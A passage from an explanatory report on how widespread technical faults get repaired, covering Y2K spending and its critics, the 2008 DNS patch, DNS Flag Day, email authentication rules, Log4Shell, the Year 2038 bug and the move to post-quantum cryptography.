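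Coordination therefore helps to explain the joint tests, how quickly the late starters worked and perhaps why the public stayed calm. It is a weaker explanation of why most owners repaired their systems at all, since they expected to suffer the failures themselves and had the authority and usually the money to prevent them.

### What the repairs cost

Nobody knows the total cost, partly because organisations counted it in different ways. The Senate Special Committee and others give a wide range of estimates.

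| What the estimate covers | Amount | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Private organisations worldwide | $200 billion | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
| The world | $320 billion | International Data Corporation, a research firm |
| The world | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist |
| US government and businesses | $100 billion | US Commerce Department |
| The United States | $150 billion to $225 billion | Gartner |

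Some of this money paid for things organisations would have bought anyway. The Commerce Department noted that firms had brought forward purchases of new software and equipment. Many also made their first complete list of the systems they owned and got rid of some they didn't need.

The price of repairing a program fell quickly. In 1996, estimates ran from $1 to $2 per line of code on large business computers, and forecasters expected more than $4 by 1998 because skilled programmers would be scarce. Instead, the price fell to a few cents as automated tools became good at finding and correcting dates. The US Social Security agency had more than 50 million lines to check, which would have cost at least $50 million to $100 million at the 1996 prices, compared with about $1.5 million at three cents a line.

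Countries' spending differed widely, even after adjustment for the number of automated systems they had. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's adjusted spending index runs from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The center's explanations are that countries that relied more on computers spent proportionately more, that some countries' costs were more visible than others', and that late starters paid less for the same work.

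The last explanation could account for much of the gap, since a fall from $1.50 to three cents a line is fiftyfold. But repairing code was only part of the cost, and some low spenders had done less work. The Senate Special Committee reports that most fixes outside the United States were temporary clock rollbacks, with permanent repairs left for later. Even in the United States the work was incomplete. International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999) reports that Koskinen told Congress in November 1999 that "not every system will be fixed" by the deadline. Owners had, however, fixed most of the most important systems in time.

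### The case that most of the money was wasted

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, even in places that had done little to prepare. Quiggin argues from this that most of the money spent on preparation was wasted. He thinks organisations should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed the rest only if they failed.

He points to Italy, Eastern Europe and the many small businesses that prepared little and suffered no serious harm. He doubts that Italy escaped because it was less advanced, since old programs were the most likely to have two-digit years and countries with the oldest computers should therefore have had the most trouble. He also argues that people could have predicted before the deadline that there would be few serious failures. If 35% of failures were due in 1999, about twice as many would follow from 2000 onwards. No critical system had reportedly failed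 in 1999, although many organisations had already started their 2000 financial year, so the best estimate of critical failures from 2000 onwards was also zero.

Quiggin attributes the overspending to managers' incentive to avoid blame. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for the savings but a lot of blame for a failure. Recommending that everything be repaired carried almost no risk, because managers could always cite a quiet New Year as proof that the repairs had worked. He thinks the threat of lawsuits strengthened this bias in the United States and other English-speaking countries.

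The Air Force interviews support him on this. One official told the National Academies' researchers that staff felt obliged to act on almost any risk that anyone mentioned, unless they could guarantee there was no chance of an error. Fear of lawsuits thus pushed organisations to make repairs and discouraged them from publishing the test results that would have shown which repairs were unnecessary.

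### Anderson's survey of Cambridge

Anderson published similar doubts on 11 December 1999, before the outcome was known. He had sat on Cambridge University's Y2K committee, which asked more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges to list their systems and check them. Their work ranged from treating patients and running particle accelerators to housing and feeding students. Most of their systems were fine, and the faulty ones fell into five groups.

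| What would happen | Example | What the university did |
|---|---|---|
| The clock would need resetting by hand | Most of the faulty personal computers | Planned to reset them in January |
| The failure wouldn't matter to the users | A heart recorder that would put the wrong date on its tape | Left it alone |
| Only the researchers who built the device would suffer | Home-made laboratory instruments | Left the decision to them |
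| The device would fail without a patch | Medical and laboratory scanners | Installed patches from the suppliers |
| The device would fail and had no patch | Radiation counters, alarms and door-entry systems | Replaced it |

Anderson concluded that none of the faults would have seriously harmed the university's operations even if staff had ignored them until January. If an electronic door system failed, someone could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. His laboratory issued only 200 to 300 cheques a month and could have written them by hand. He thought small firms that had done nothing were being rational and that the government was wrong to press them to act.

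However, suppliers had patched all the major equipment with a Y2K fault, and Anderson set aside everything they had patched before he judged how serious the remaining faults were. His survey is therefore good evidence that an ordinary organisation gained little by investigating its own equipment, but it doesn't show that the manufacturers could have done nothing. He thought they would surely have been sued if they hadn't supplied the patches.

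### Replies to the sceptics

Repairs by vendors also help explain why places that did little had so few failures. According to an article in The Conversation, vendors had distributed patches worldwide, which protected people who hadn't prepared. Umpleby notes that only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that balance loads in power grids, water networks and pipelines. A utility in a country with no national programme could buy from the same manufacturer as one in the United States and get the same fix.

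Late starters also had better tools and could skip equipment that others had found to be safe. Quiggin replies that this doesn't fit the official claim that huge numbers of individual devices needed detailed checks. He also asks why Australia, which spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, didn't copy Italy. That is a fair question for any one country, but waiting worked only if others went first. If everyone had waited, nobody would have known which machines to skip, and the tools might not have been ready. The late starters partly relied on work done by the early ones, which tended to be the organisations that depended most on computers and faced the greatest risk from waiting.

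Another reply is that many failures never became public. Surveys before the new year found that more than 70% of US companies had already had Y2K faults, almost all of them unknown to the public. On the international center's website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of those countries. The publicly known failures included delayed Medicare payments, an outage at Hong Kong's futures exchange and the temporary loss of a US intelligence satellite system.

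This reply also supports the sceptics, because a company that could repair a fault so quickly that its customers never noticed could probably have waited for the fault to appear. Quiggin draws this conclusion about small businesses.

His forecast from the 1999 figures is weaker. If three critical failures were expected worldwide in 1999, and they occurred independently, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none, and five or six more would be expected from 2000 onwards. A clean record in 1999 was therefore reassuring, but it couldn't rule out a handful of serious failures. It also came after several years of repairs, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened without them.

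### What the evidence can settle

The tests and the known failures show that the fault was real. They also support the sceptics' view that the feared failures would be rare, even without repairs, in small organisations with simple alternatives and in most embedded chips.

The evidence is much weaker for the large central systems of banks, governments and insurers. Their owners repaired nearly all of them, so there is no comparable unrepaired group. It might not have been possible to fix these systems after they failed. Anderson knew from his years in banking that a substantial change to such software could take years and a bank could collapse overnight if its systems stopped. Quiggin himself makes an exception for critical systems. The disagreement is mostly about how much of the money was spent on everything else, and nobody has a reliable breakdown. Quiggin found that neither the Australian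 nor the US government had published a proper comparison of costs and benefits.

Owners decided whether to make repairs before any of this was known, based on the losses they expected. Exaggerated warnings and the threat of lawsuits increased those expected losses, which made repair look worthwhile to firms that could safely have waited. The Y2K repair was therefore fast partly because owners were more afraid than they needed to be, and owners who judge the risk more accurately may act more slowly.

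## What has ended other shared faults quickly?

Few shared faults come with a deadline like 1 January 2000, so anyone who wants thousands of operators to act at about the same time has to coordinate them. In 2008, the makers of Domain Name System (DNS) software prepared their patches in secret and released them on the same day.

### A patch that vendors released together

DNS turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. An Internet provider usually runs a resolver, a server that looks up names for the provider's customers and stores the answers for a while. When the resolver has no stored answer, it asks an authoritative server, which holds the official records for that name.

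A resolver attaches a random number, one of 65,536, to each question and accepts only a reply with the same number. An attacker could send forged replies with guessed numbers, but once the real reply arrived, the resolver stored it and didn't ask again for hours or days. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait:

1. The attacker makes the resolver look up a name that doesn't exist, such as 1.google.com.
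2. Before Google's server can reply, the attacker sends a burst of forged replies, each with a different number and a false address for Google's servers.
3. If no number matches in time, the attacker tries again with 2.google.com, then 3.google.com, and so on.

Kaminsky's tests succeeded in as little as ten seconds, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008). The interim fix was to send each question from a random port as well. With about 16,000 possible ports, the attacker has to guess among about a billion combinations instead of 65,536.

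The weakness was in the design of DNS, so it affected many vendors' products. O'Connor (2008), who helped Microsoft host an emergency meeting about it on 31 March, writes in *DNS* that no single provider could fix the problem. Sixteen experts and vendors attended, according to Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet, we have a problem*. CERT/CC then contacted about 150 vendors. Attackers often study a patch to find the hole it closes, so a vendor that released its patch early would have protected its own customers while exposing everyone else's. The group therefore agreed to release their patches together on 8 July, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the details for 30 days.

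How fast operators installed the patches depends on which servers one counts. In *Responsible Disclosure*, Faber (2008) used traffic records to follow a sample of servers. In *Patching Nameservers*, Lendl (2008) tracked busy resolvers in Austria. Dark Reading's *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* gives results from a test on Kaminsky's website, whose users were probably more worried than most.

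| Servers | Share still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Faber's sample | 62% at the start, 25% after a month |
| Busy Austrian resolvers | 66% on 21 July, 62% on 27 July |
| Servers tested on Kaminsky's website | 85% on 8 and 9 July, just over 50% on 25 July |

The unpatched Austrian resolvers sent only 42% of the queries, which shows that larger operators had patched faster. The vulnerable share of home computers also fell quickly in Faber's data, from 70% to 47% after the first weekend, probably because many of them installed updates automatically.

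Some resolvers stayed vulnerable for much longer. Hilton, Deccio and Davis (2023), in *Fourteen Years in the Life*, examined the queries that resolvers sent to one of the 13 root servers at the top of DNS. The share of resolvers with poorly randomised ports took about three years to halve, and in 2021 it was still 4.4%, or about 193,000 resolvers. They counted all resolvers equally, whatever their size, which helps to explain why progress looks slower than in Faber's sample. Some operators may also have upgraded to a version that switched between only eight ports, too few to stop the attack.

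Most of the administrators who hadn't patched knew about the flaw. In a DNSstuff survey reported by eWeek, more than 45% of them said they lacked the staff, 24% said they lacked the expertise, and 30% were unaware of the problem.

The joint release gave operators of the main products a patch to install on the first day. In November 2026, by contrast, some suppliers had nothing ready for Java users two days after the disclosure. But the secrecy around the joint release made installation harder, because administrators had to change an essential service without knowing why, and some security researchers publicly doubted that the flaw was serious. An explanation of the flaw leaked on 21 July. Working attack code appeared two days later, and investigators had confirmed real attacks by 30 July.

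Faber concludes that the months of private preparation added little risk and that 30 days between patch and disclosure would have been enough. The second conclusion seems optimistic, since a quarter of the servers in his sample were still vulnerable after a month.

### Why nobody wanted to drop the workaround alone

A DNS extension called EDNS, introduced in 1999, lets servers exchange longer messages and extra security data. An authoritative server that doesn't support it should reply with an error, so the resolver can immediately resend the query without it. Some servers, and some firewalls in front of them, ignored the query instead. Resolvers couldn't distinguish this silence from a lost message or a dead server, so their makers added a workaround that made the resolver wait, then repeat the query without EDNS.

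The workaround slowed down lookups and hid the fault from the people who could repair it. CZ.NIC's *Together for better stability, speed and further extensibility of the DNS ecosystem* explains that faulty servers appeared to work, so nobody had a reason to fix them permanently. (CZ.NIC runs the Czech Republic's Internet domain and makes a resolver.)

Suppose a shop's website depends on one of these faulty servers, and a single Internet provider drops the workaround. The provider's customers can't reach the shop, but their neighbours who use another provider can, so the customers conclude that their provider has broken something. In 2016 a contributor to the NANOG mailing list made the general point that people complain to whichever company is easiest to phone, and that the company must then prove to someone non-technical that the fault lies elsewhere. He recalled a colleague's remark that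 a single support call could wipe out all the profit a provider would ever make from a customer.

If every provider drops the workaround, nobody can reach the shop. The complaints then go to its owner, who can get the server fixed. So each provider had reason to drop the workaround only if the others did too.

Four makers of DNS software announced in March 2018 that their new releases would omit the workaround after 1 February 2019, which they called DNS Flag Day. Google, Cloudflare and Quad9, which run public resolvers, later joined them. Castro, who worked on New Zealand's domain registry, writes in *DNS Flag day, the aftermath* that the resolver operators' support gave the date "more bite", because people had expected a slow rollout as operators upgraded.

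When the .nz registry began its tests, over 8,000 domains were at risk of failing on 1 February 2019. By the end of January, that number had fallen by about 94%, to 508. The registry had also run a publicity campaign and pursued the owners of affected domains, so the threat of failure doesn't explain the whole drop. But a registry has a much stronger argument when it can tell an owner "your site will stop working on 1 February" than when it can only say that the server doesn't follow a standard.

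The resolvers changed more slowly. APNIC's *Measuring the impact of DNS Flag Day* (2019) describes tests in which researchers had about 19,000 resolvers look up names on a deliberately faulty server.

| Date | Resolvers that no longer used the workaround |
|---|---|
| Just before 1 February 2019 | 15% |
| 1 June 2019 | 42% |
| August 2019 | 43.9% |

Most of the rise came from Google, which completed its change between mid-March and late April. OpenDNS, a public resolver listed as taking part, kept the workaround throughout. ISC's *DNS Flag Day* explains that older versions of BIND, a widely used DNS program, also kept it because BIND's maker avoids unnecessary changes to stable releases. When the researchers instead counted each resolver address that contacted their faulty server, the share without the workaround rose only from about 35% to 40% in six months.

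So most of the .nz owners repaired their servers to avoid a failure, but six months later more than half of the tested resolvers still wouldn't have caused it. The owners had to decide in advance, and the date was credible enough to act on.

Operators who acted together still got some of the blame. In May 2019, one operator complained on a mailing list of DNS-OARC, an association for DNS operators and researchers, that some owners of faulty servers "still think it is our fault" when someone contacts them (DNS-OARC, 2019).

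### Mail that Google and Yahoo turn away

Email's design lets a sender put almost any address in the "From" line. Domain owners can make forgery harder by publishing a list of the servers that may send their mail (SPF), adding a signature to each message (DKIM), and telling receivers what to do with mail that fails these checks (DMARC).

For years, adoption of SPF and DMARC was voluntary. The Measurement Factory, which surveys DNS servers, found SPF in use at about 5% of the domains it checked in 2006 and 16.7% in 2008, according to eWeek. DMARC came later and was still rare at the start of 2024. Warren (2024), in *One month of Google and Yahoo’s new requirements for bulk senders*, reports that 91.38% of the world's domains had no DMARC record. Even among large companies, a third had none.

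In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would need DMARC from February 2024 (dmarcian, *The Rise of DMARC Adoption*). The threshold for bulk senders was about 5,000 messages a day.

A hypothetical shop shows how this changed the decision. Authentication costs the shop $500 to set up and prevents forgeries that cost it $100 a year, so the shop keeps putting it off. Its newsletter brings in $5,000 a month, and 40% of the readers use Gmail or Yahoo. Once those providers refuse unauthenticated mail, the shop could lose $2,000 a month. It now has good reason to pay the $500, whatever other senders do.

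Domain owners added nearly 800,000 DMARC records between the start of 2024 and early March. Warren doesn't give a total for comparison, so it isn't clear how far the 91% had fallen. Her company, Red Sift, also sells email security and benefits from interest in the rules. Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, since many domains never send bulk mail, and owners can use a DMARC record just to get reports of forged messages, without asking receivers to block them. The share of bulk mail that passes the checks would be a better measure of success. Still, the sudden increase after years of slow progress suggests that many owners acted because of the rules.

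Google and Yahoo phased in enforcement. DMARCguard's *Gmail & Yahoo Bulk-Sender Readiness*, a vendor's page and so a weak source, states that they only deferred unauthenticated bulk mail for 21 months, which gave administrators time to notice and fix the problem. Gmail began permanently rejecting mail from repeat offenders in November 2025, and Yahoo followed in early 2026. Meanwhile, Microsoft had announced similar plans, according to Fleck (2024) in *4 best practices for bulk email senders*.

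### Why developers still download Log4Shell

The CSRB expected Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, to remain in some systems for a decade or longer. Log4j records events such as failed logins. Vulnerable versions treated certain text in those records as an instruction to fetch and run code from another computer, so an attacker could take over a server by, for example, typing a specially written username. Attackers tried to exploit the flaw nearly a million times in the first 72 hours after its disclosure in December 2021, according to ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on*.

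Log4j's maintainers released safe versions the same month. Java developers usually get such components from a public registry called Maven Central, which makes it possible to see which versions they choose.

| Period | Share of Log4j downloads that were vulnerable |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | Nearly half |
| 4 February to 10 March 2022 | 41% |
| 2025 | 13% |

The figures come from Sonatype, which maintains Maven Central. It sells tools for finding vulnerable components, so it has a commercial interest in publicising the problem. Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025) counts almost 300 million downloads of Log4j that year, and 13% of those would be about 39 million. ITPro's *The open source ecosystem is booming thanks to AI* gives the latest figure, 42 million vulnerable downloads in 2025, from Sonatype's 2026 report.

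The download count doesn't show how many servers are vulnerable. Many companies automatically rebuild their programs and may download every component again each time. About 115,000 neglected projects, each rebuilt this way once a day for a year, would account for all 42 million downloads. Some downloads come from researchers and attackers running tests, according to HEAL Security's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software*. But a server that nobody has rebuilt since 2021 may still run the flawed version without adding to the count.

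Developers often don't know that they are using Log4j. Imagine a hospital's booking program that uses a library for printing reports, and suppose the library in turn uses Log4j. The program's developer asked only for the printing library, and the build software fetched Log4j automatically. The usual repair takes several people:

1. The maintainer of the printing library switches to a safe version of Log4j and publishes a new release.
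2. The developer of the booking program adopts that release, then tests and ships the program again.
3. The hospital installs the new program.

If the library's maintainer has abandoned it, the developer can still set the build software to use a safe version of Log4j. But the developer has to know that Log4j is there and check that the library works with the new version. If the developer has also stopped maintaining their own software, the build machine may keep downloading the flawed version every night without anyone checking.

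Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* reports a similar explanation from Sonatype, which says that developers choose components once and never revisit them, and that nested components are hard to see. Across all open-source components, about 95% of vulnerable downloads had a safer version available, so missing fixes are probably not the main problem. However, a fix for Log4j is of limited use to developers who depend on it through another library and are waiting for that library's maintainer to update.

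The vulnerable share also varies by country, from 29% in India and 28% in China to 9% in the United States and 8% in France. Developers everywhere could get the same free fix, so the gap presumably reflects how they maintain their projects.

Sonatype could have acted as a gatekeeper for Log4j by removing the flawed versions from Maven Central. Every build that requested one would then have failed until someone updated it. ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable* quotes an argument from early 2022 that removal could do more harm than the flaw, because some people have legitimate reasons, or even a legal duty, to rebuild older software. Removal also wouldn't have repaired servers that were already running. Still, the registry could perhaps have blocked automatic downloads while letting people request an old version deliberately, which would have forced the owners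 of neglected projects to decide whether to update.

### What gatekeepers cost

A rule that a large company can meet in an hour can shut out a small one. A help page for the mailing service of the Barreau du Québec, the province's bar association, says the only way to meet the 2024 mail rules is to use a domain that the sender owns and whose DNS records the sender controls. A lawyer or local club that sends its newsletter from a free Gmail address therefore has to buy a domain and either learn to configure it or pay someone to do so. The high threshold for bulk senders exempts small senders from only some of the rules, because others apply to everyone, as Ville de Montréal's *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024* explains.

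Mailing services can soften the effect of new requirements on senders. In *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024*, Transports Québec told its users that some of the requirements were "beyond our control", but promised to send mail from a temporary address for any who weren't ready. The messages would get through, but recipients would see an unfamiliar sender.

Gatekeepers can also choose rules that mainly solve their own problems. Google and Yahoo set the requirements for senders, who had to do the work of meeting them. The makers of DNS software likewise gained simpler code by dropping the workaround. The day before DNS Flag Day, Petach (2019) wrote in *DNS Flag Day, Friday, Feb 1st, 2019* that he objected to supposed competitors agreeing to hold everyone else to an "arbitrary timeline", though not to new software that stopped tolerating faulty servers. He hoped the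 companies' lawyers had checked whether the pact counted as collusion. He offered no evidence that the companies had used it to harm a rival, but a similar agreement could in principle impose a change that benefited only its members.

Mistakes spread faster when many systems change together. The 2008 DNS patches slowed some busy servers and clashed with certain firewalls. Kaminsky said 15% of the 500 largest US companies had tried to patch but had trouble with network address translation (NAT), which can undo the random choice of ports. Because vendors released the patches together, operators faced these problems in the same few weeks, while attackers were racing to exploit the flaw.

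A gatekeeper can limit the damage by moving gradually. Google dropped the DNS workaround on some of its resolvers first, as Dupuy (2019) announced in *Google Public DNS participation in DNS Flag Day*. It took until late April to finish. The Indonesian exchange waited until about 90% of routes had signed records before it rejected invalid routes. Urgent security patches leave much less time for a gradual change.

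Defenders of gatekeepers reply that tolerating a fault also does harm, usually to people who didn't cause it. The DNS workaround delayed lookups even when a server was simply down, because the resolver kept retrying. Infoblox's *The History of DNS Flag Day* calls it silly to penalise everyone on the Internet for a few programs that ignored a 20-year-old extension. CZ.NIC adds that the accumulated workarounds made it impossible to deploy a defence against attacks that flood websites with traffic. Mark Andrews, an engineer at ISC, defended the long notice period in *DNS Flag Day, Friday, Feb 1st, 2019*. He wrote that people would have complained without it, and that owners had already fixed many servers and firewalls by the eve of the change.

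This defence is stronger for DNS than for mail. Petach suggested that someone create a resolver outside what he called the "cabal", and OpenDNS still offered the old behaviour, so anyone who lost access to a website could switch to it. A newsletter's sender has no such option, because readers choose their own mailbox providers.

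## Which conditions separate fast fixes from slow ones?

The repairs described so far point to seven conditions that may speed up a repair. The list is useful during a repair only if people can check each condition before they know the outcome.

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone benefit above cost | Would a typical operator gain more than it pays if nobody else adopted the fix? |
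| Works without others changing | Can an operator install the fix and drop the old version while everyone else stays as they are? |
| Fixed date of failure | Will unrepaired systems fail on a date that nobody can postpone? |
| Known and reachable owners | Can someone list most of the owners and contact them? |
| Gatekeeper | Does a party that most owners depend on refuse those who haven't adopted the fix? |
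| No cheap private substitute | Is the fix the cheapest way for an owner to avoid most of the harm? |
| Verification | Can someone other than the owner test whether a system has the fix? |

A fix can be worth adopting alone even if completing it depends on others. A new Indian mobile network can save money with IPv6, but it has to keep IPv4 at its edge to reach networks that haven't switched. Conversely, the owner of a hijacked camera can clean it up without anyone's help but gains almost nothing by doing so.

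### Six repairs compared

In the table below, "partly" means that a condition holds for some owners or for some of the work.

| Condition | IPv6 | Origin validation | Path validation | Y2K | 2008 DNS patch | Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone benefit above cost | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Works without others changing | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Fixed date of failure | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
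| Known and reachable owners | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Gatekeeper | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| No cheap private substitute | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Verification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| **Result** | 40% to 50% of users after 30 years | Two-thirds of routes signed, far fewer networks filtering | Under 3% of networks list their providers | Most critical systems ready in time | 75% of one sample safe after a month | 59% of downloads safe within three months, 87% in 2025 |

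Several of these scores are debatable. Engineers could forecast when IPv4 addresses would run out, which seems to have given IPv6 a fixed date. But nothing stopped working when the central pool ran out, because newcomers could share addresses.

Origin validation scores "no" for stand-alone benefit because the first address holder to sign a route record gained nothing from it. Publishing a signed record is worthwhile now that many large networks filter routes, so an operator's reasons to adopt can improve over time while the score stays the same.

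The absence of an easy substitute for the fix is the hardest condition to score. A small network can leave filtering to its provider. Origin validation already stops the simplest hijacks, so path validation is less valuable. Many owners of Y2K-affected systems outside the United States turned back their clocks, which got them past the deadline but left the fault in place.

Log4Shell's scores depend on how a developer got Log4j and where it runs. A developer who chose it directly could upgrade it alone, but one who got it through another library might not be able to. An outsider could try the attack on an exposed server but couldn't see copies deep inside a company's network.

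Adding up the scores would be misleading, because cases with the same total can be fixed at very different speeds. If "yes" counts as one point and "partly" as half a point, Log4Shell and origin validation both score 3 out of 7. Most Log4j downloads were safe within three months, but origin validation has been much slower, and engineers were already arguing about signed routes in 2011.

The early results best match whether a fix was worth making even if no one else made it. In the three cases where it was, most operators acted quickly, or at least on time. Knowing who owns the affected systems and being able to test them from outside clearly wasn't enough, since both routing repairs meet these conditions and are still incomplete. These conditions may matter more for reaching the operators who remain after the early fixes. Log4j's users were hard to identify, whereas contacting the owners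 of servers with Heartbleed led to some further patching.

### The Year 2038 fault

Many computers store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. A signed 32-bit number can hold values up to 2,147,483,647, which the count will reach at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. A second later the number becomes negative, and programs may read it as 13 December 1901. Storing the time in 64 bits postpones the limit by about 292 billion years.

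Like Y2K, the year 2038 bug can cause failures before the date itself. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Bug de l'an 2038* mentions problems in industrial products with certificates that expire after January 2038. It predicts many scattered malfunctions rather than one worldwide crash.

The main operating systems are well advanced in moving to 64-bit time. According to its manual, quoted in the forum thread *Do we have a plan for 2038?*, FreeBSD uses 64-bit time on every type of processor it supports except the old 32-bit PC. Maruccia reports in *Debian plots fix for Y2K38 bug by upgrading to 64-bit timekeeping* that Debian's developers chose their Trixie release for the change and included 32-bit versions. Some of this work fell to very few people. At one stage, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, Deepa Dinamani was the only person helping Arnd Bergmann with the Linux kernel.

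However, programmers are still creating new copies of the fault. *Pulling 32-bit time_t Asbestos out of the Open Source Ecosystem*, the announcement for a 2026 working session at the open-source developer conference FOSDEM, warns that libraries and tools for building embedded devices still ship with 32-bit time, and that many 64-bit systems depend on them. Some file formats also have the limit built in, so an owner may have to convert stored data as well as update the software.

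The affected devices include payment terminals, routers, cars and industrial equipment. Kaspersky's *Epochalypse Now* says millions of them will need updating or replacing, but it gives no exact count. Kaspersky also sells security software. Maruccia reports that Debian's developers expect a common 32-bit processor type to remain relevant in new devices for another ten years.

The longer a product lasts, the earlier its manufacturer has to stop making faulty ones. If a manufacturer's devices last 15 years and can't receive updates, it had to stop making faulty ones by January 2023 to have none in use by January 2038. If it switches at the end of 2026, four years' worth of faulty devices will still be running in January 2038.

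Engineers sometimes foresee the problem but can't prevent it. Jonno (2012), in *The end of the word in 2038*, described working on a 32-bit controller that would stay in production for 15 to 20 years, in machines that would each last another 15 to 20, so the last of them could still be running in 2052. Jonno wrote that all the engineers knew about the fault but that the managers "either don't care or don't understand". This is one anonymous comment, but it matches how managers behaved ten years before Y2K.

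Year 2038 therefore has a fixed date, as Y2K did, but the owners of the affected systems are less well informed. A bank that fixes its own accounts avoids its own losses, as it did in 1999. The owner of a router may not know that it stores the time in 32 bits, and only the manufacturer can write the update. The Epochalypse Project, a group working on the problem, lists unclear ownership and opaque supply chains among the obstacles. Based on the seven conditions, most large central systems will probably be ready, but many devices won't be. Many of those devices may do no harm, since most embedded chips turned out not to matter in Y2K.

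Some researchers want operators to treat the fault as a security flaw, because an attacker who can change a device's clock can trigger it before 2038. This would give owners a reason to act now. OffSeq's *The Y2K38 Bug Is a Vulnerability, Not Just a Date Problem*, a brief secondhand summary, names a line of fuel-tank gauges as affected and says vendors have begun releasing patches.

### Replacing the web's encryption

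When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the server use public-key cryptography for two jobs. Key exchange gives them a shared secret for encrypting their traffic. Authentication uses certificates and digital signatures to prove that the server belongs to the website the browser requested. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the methods that most systems now use for both jobs. Post-quantum cryptography replaces those methods with ones designed to resist quantum attacks.

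The work became more urgent in December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography after AI companies reported discoveries that weaken some current cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Apple, Google, Microsoft and five other companies issued a joint statement urging the same. Officials haven't disclosed what the discoveries are. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (Martin, 2026) quotes a British official as saying there is "no immediate threat".

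The move to post-quantum cryptography is much further along for key exchange than for authentication. In June 2026, post-quantum encryption protected over two-thirds of browser traffic to Cloudflare, according to *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*, by Cloudflare's Goldberg and Voci. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* gives a lower figure for Firefox, which also connects to servers outside Cloudflare's network. *Let's stay encrypted* (Westerbaan, 2026) cites a survey of popular websites, and *Automatic Key Exchange*, by Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit, reports measurements of the servers that Cloudflare's customers run themselves, from which Cloudflare fetches their pages.

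| What the figure counts | Date | Share with post-quantum protection |
|---|---|---|
| Browser traffic to Cloudflare | June 2026 | Over two-thirds |
| Secure connections that Firefox opens | December 2026 | 52% |
| The million most popular websites | February 2026 | 41% |
| Cloudflare customers' own servers | September 2026 | 12.8% |
| Certificates from publicly trusted authorities | December 2026 | None |

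Post-quantum key exchange works only if both the browser and the server support it, so neither side can benefit from adopting it alone. It still spread quickly because a few companies control much of both ends. Chrome turned it on by default in October 2024, according to Chrome (2025), and Firefox has supported it since the same month. Cloudflare turned it on for its customers' websites. Users and most website owners didn't have to decide anything, and a browser can still use the old method with a server that lacks the new one.

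The customers' own servers have many separate owners, and only 0.5% of them supported the new method in 2023. The gap between 12.8% and two-thirds may overstate the difference, because one figure counts servers and the other counts traffic, and a few busy servers can carry a lot of traffic.

A change that Cloudflare made in 2026 gives a better comparison. Many customers' servers already supported post-quantum key exchange but kept using the old method unless someone changed a setting. When Cloudflare tried the new method first, about 0.34% of servers failed to connect, so it couldn't do that everywhere. It now tests each server separately, tries the best method on a small share of the traffic, and reverts if too many connections need a retry. Hundreds of thousands of domains gained post-quantum connections without any work by their owners. Among the domains tested, such connections rose from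 25 billion to 45 billion a day. Ahmad and colleagues, who are describing their own company's product, credit it with only "a significant part" of that growth.

### Why certificates are behind

Authentication needs more parties to change. Goldberg and Voci list certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for websites' keys), browsers, servers and the public logs that record certificates among the parties that must upgrade together. Message size is another obstacle. Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt works toward post-quantum certificates at web scale* (2026) explains that the opening messages of a typical connection carry five signatures and two public keys. With ML-DSA, the new signature standard, those messages would exceed 10 kilobytes.

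Engineers are therefore developing Merkle Tree Certificates, which let one signature cover a whole batch:

1. The authority computes a short fingerprint of each certificate in the batch.
2. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one is left.
3. It signs that last fingerprint.
4. The website sends the browser its certificate and the few fingerprints needed to recompute the last one.

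A batch of a million certificates needs 20 rounds of pairing. At 32 bytes per fingerprint, the proof takes about 640 bytes.

A website also gains little by adopting a post-quantum certificate early. An attacker can use a forged signature only while a connection is being made, so the new certificates protect nobody until someone can break the old signatures. Post-quantum encryption, by contrast, is already useful because an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it later.

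Even then, a new certificate may not protect the website that has it. If a bank adopts one, browsers may still accept old certificates because many other sites have nothing else. An attacker who can forge old signatures could then present a false certificate for the bank, as if it had never upgraded. Westerbaan describes this downgrade attack. Browsers would be accepting old certificates much as networks still accept unsigned routes. Under the plan in Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), websites will be able to tell Chrome, starting in the third quarter of 2027, to refuse old certificates for them.

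Agreeing on the fix has also been harder. Web engineers settled on one method of key exchange, and it spread quickly. In IPsec, another system for encrypting network traffic, vendors shipped incompatible methods, which Goldberg and Voci say delayed the move by years. Westerbaan lists 45 options for signatures. He would prefer one that combines an old method with a new one, but recommends the basic version of ML-DSA as the safest choice for compatibility.

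By early 2026, Chrome and Cloudflare were testing about 1,000 quantum-resistant certificates, each backed by an ordinary one, according to Ahmed in *Google is rolling out quantum-resistant HTTPS certificates in Chrome*. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, hopes to offer quantum-resistant ones to everyone in February 2027. This depends on browser makers and others, according to Linuxiac's *Let's Encrypt Plans Post-Quantum Certificates for Early 2027* (2026).

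### Deadlines on paper and in the browser

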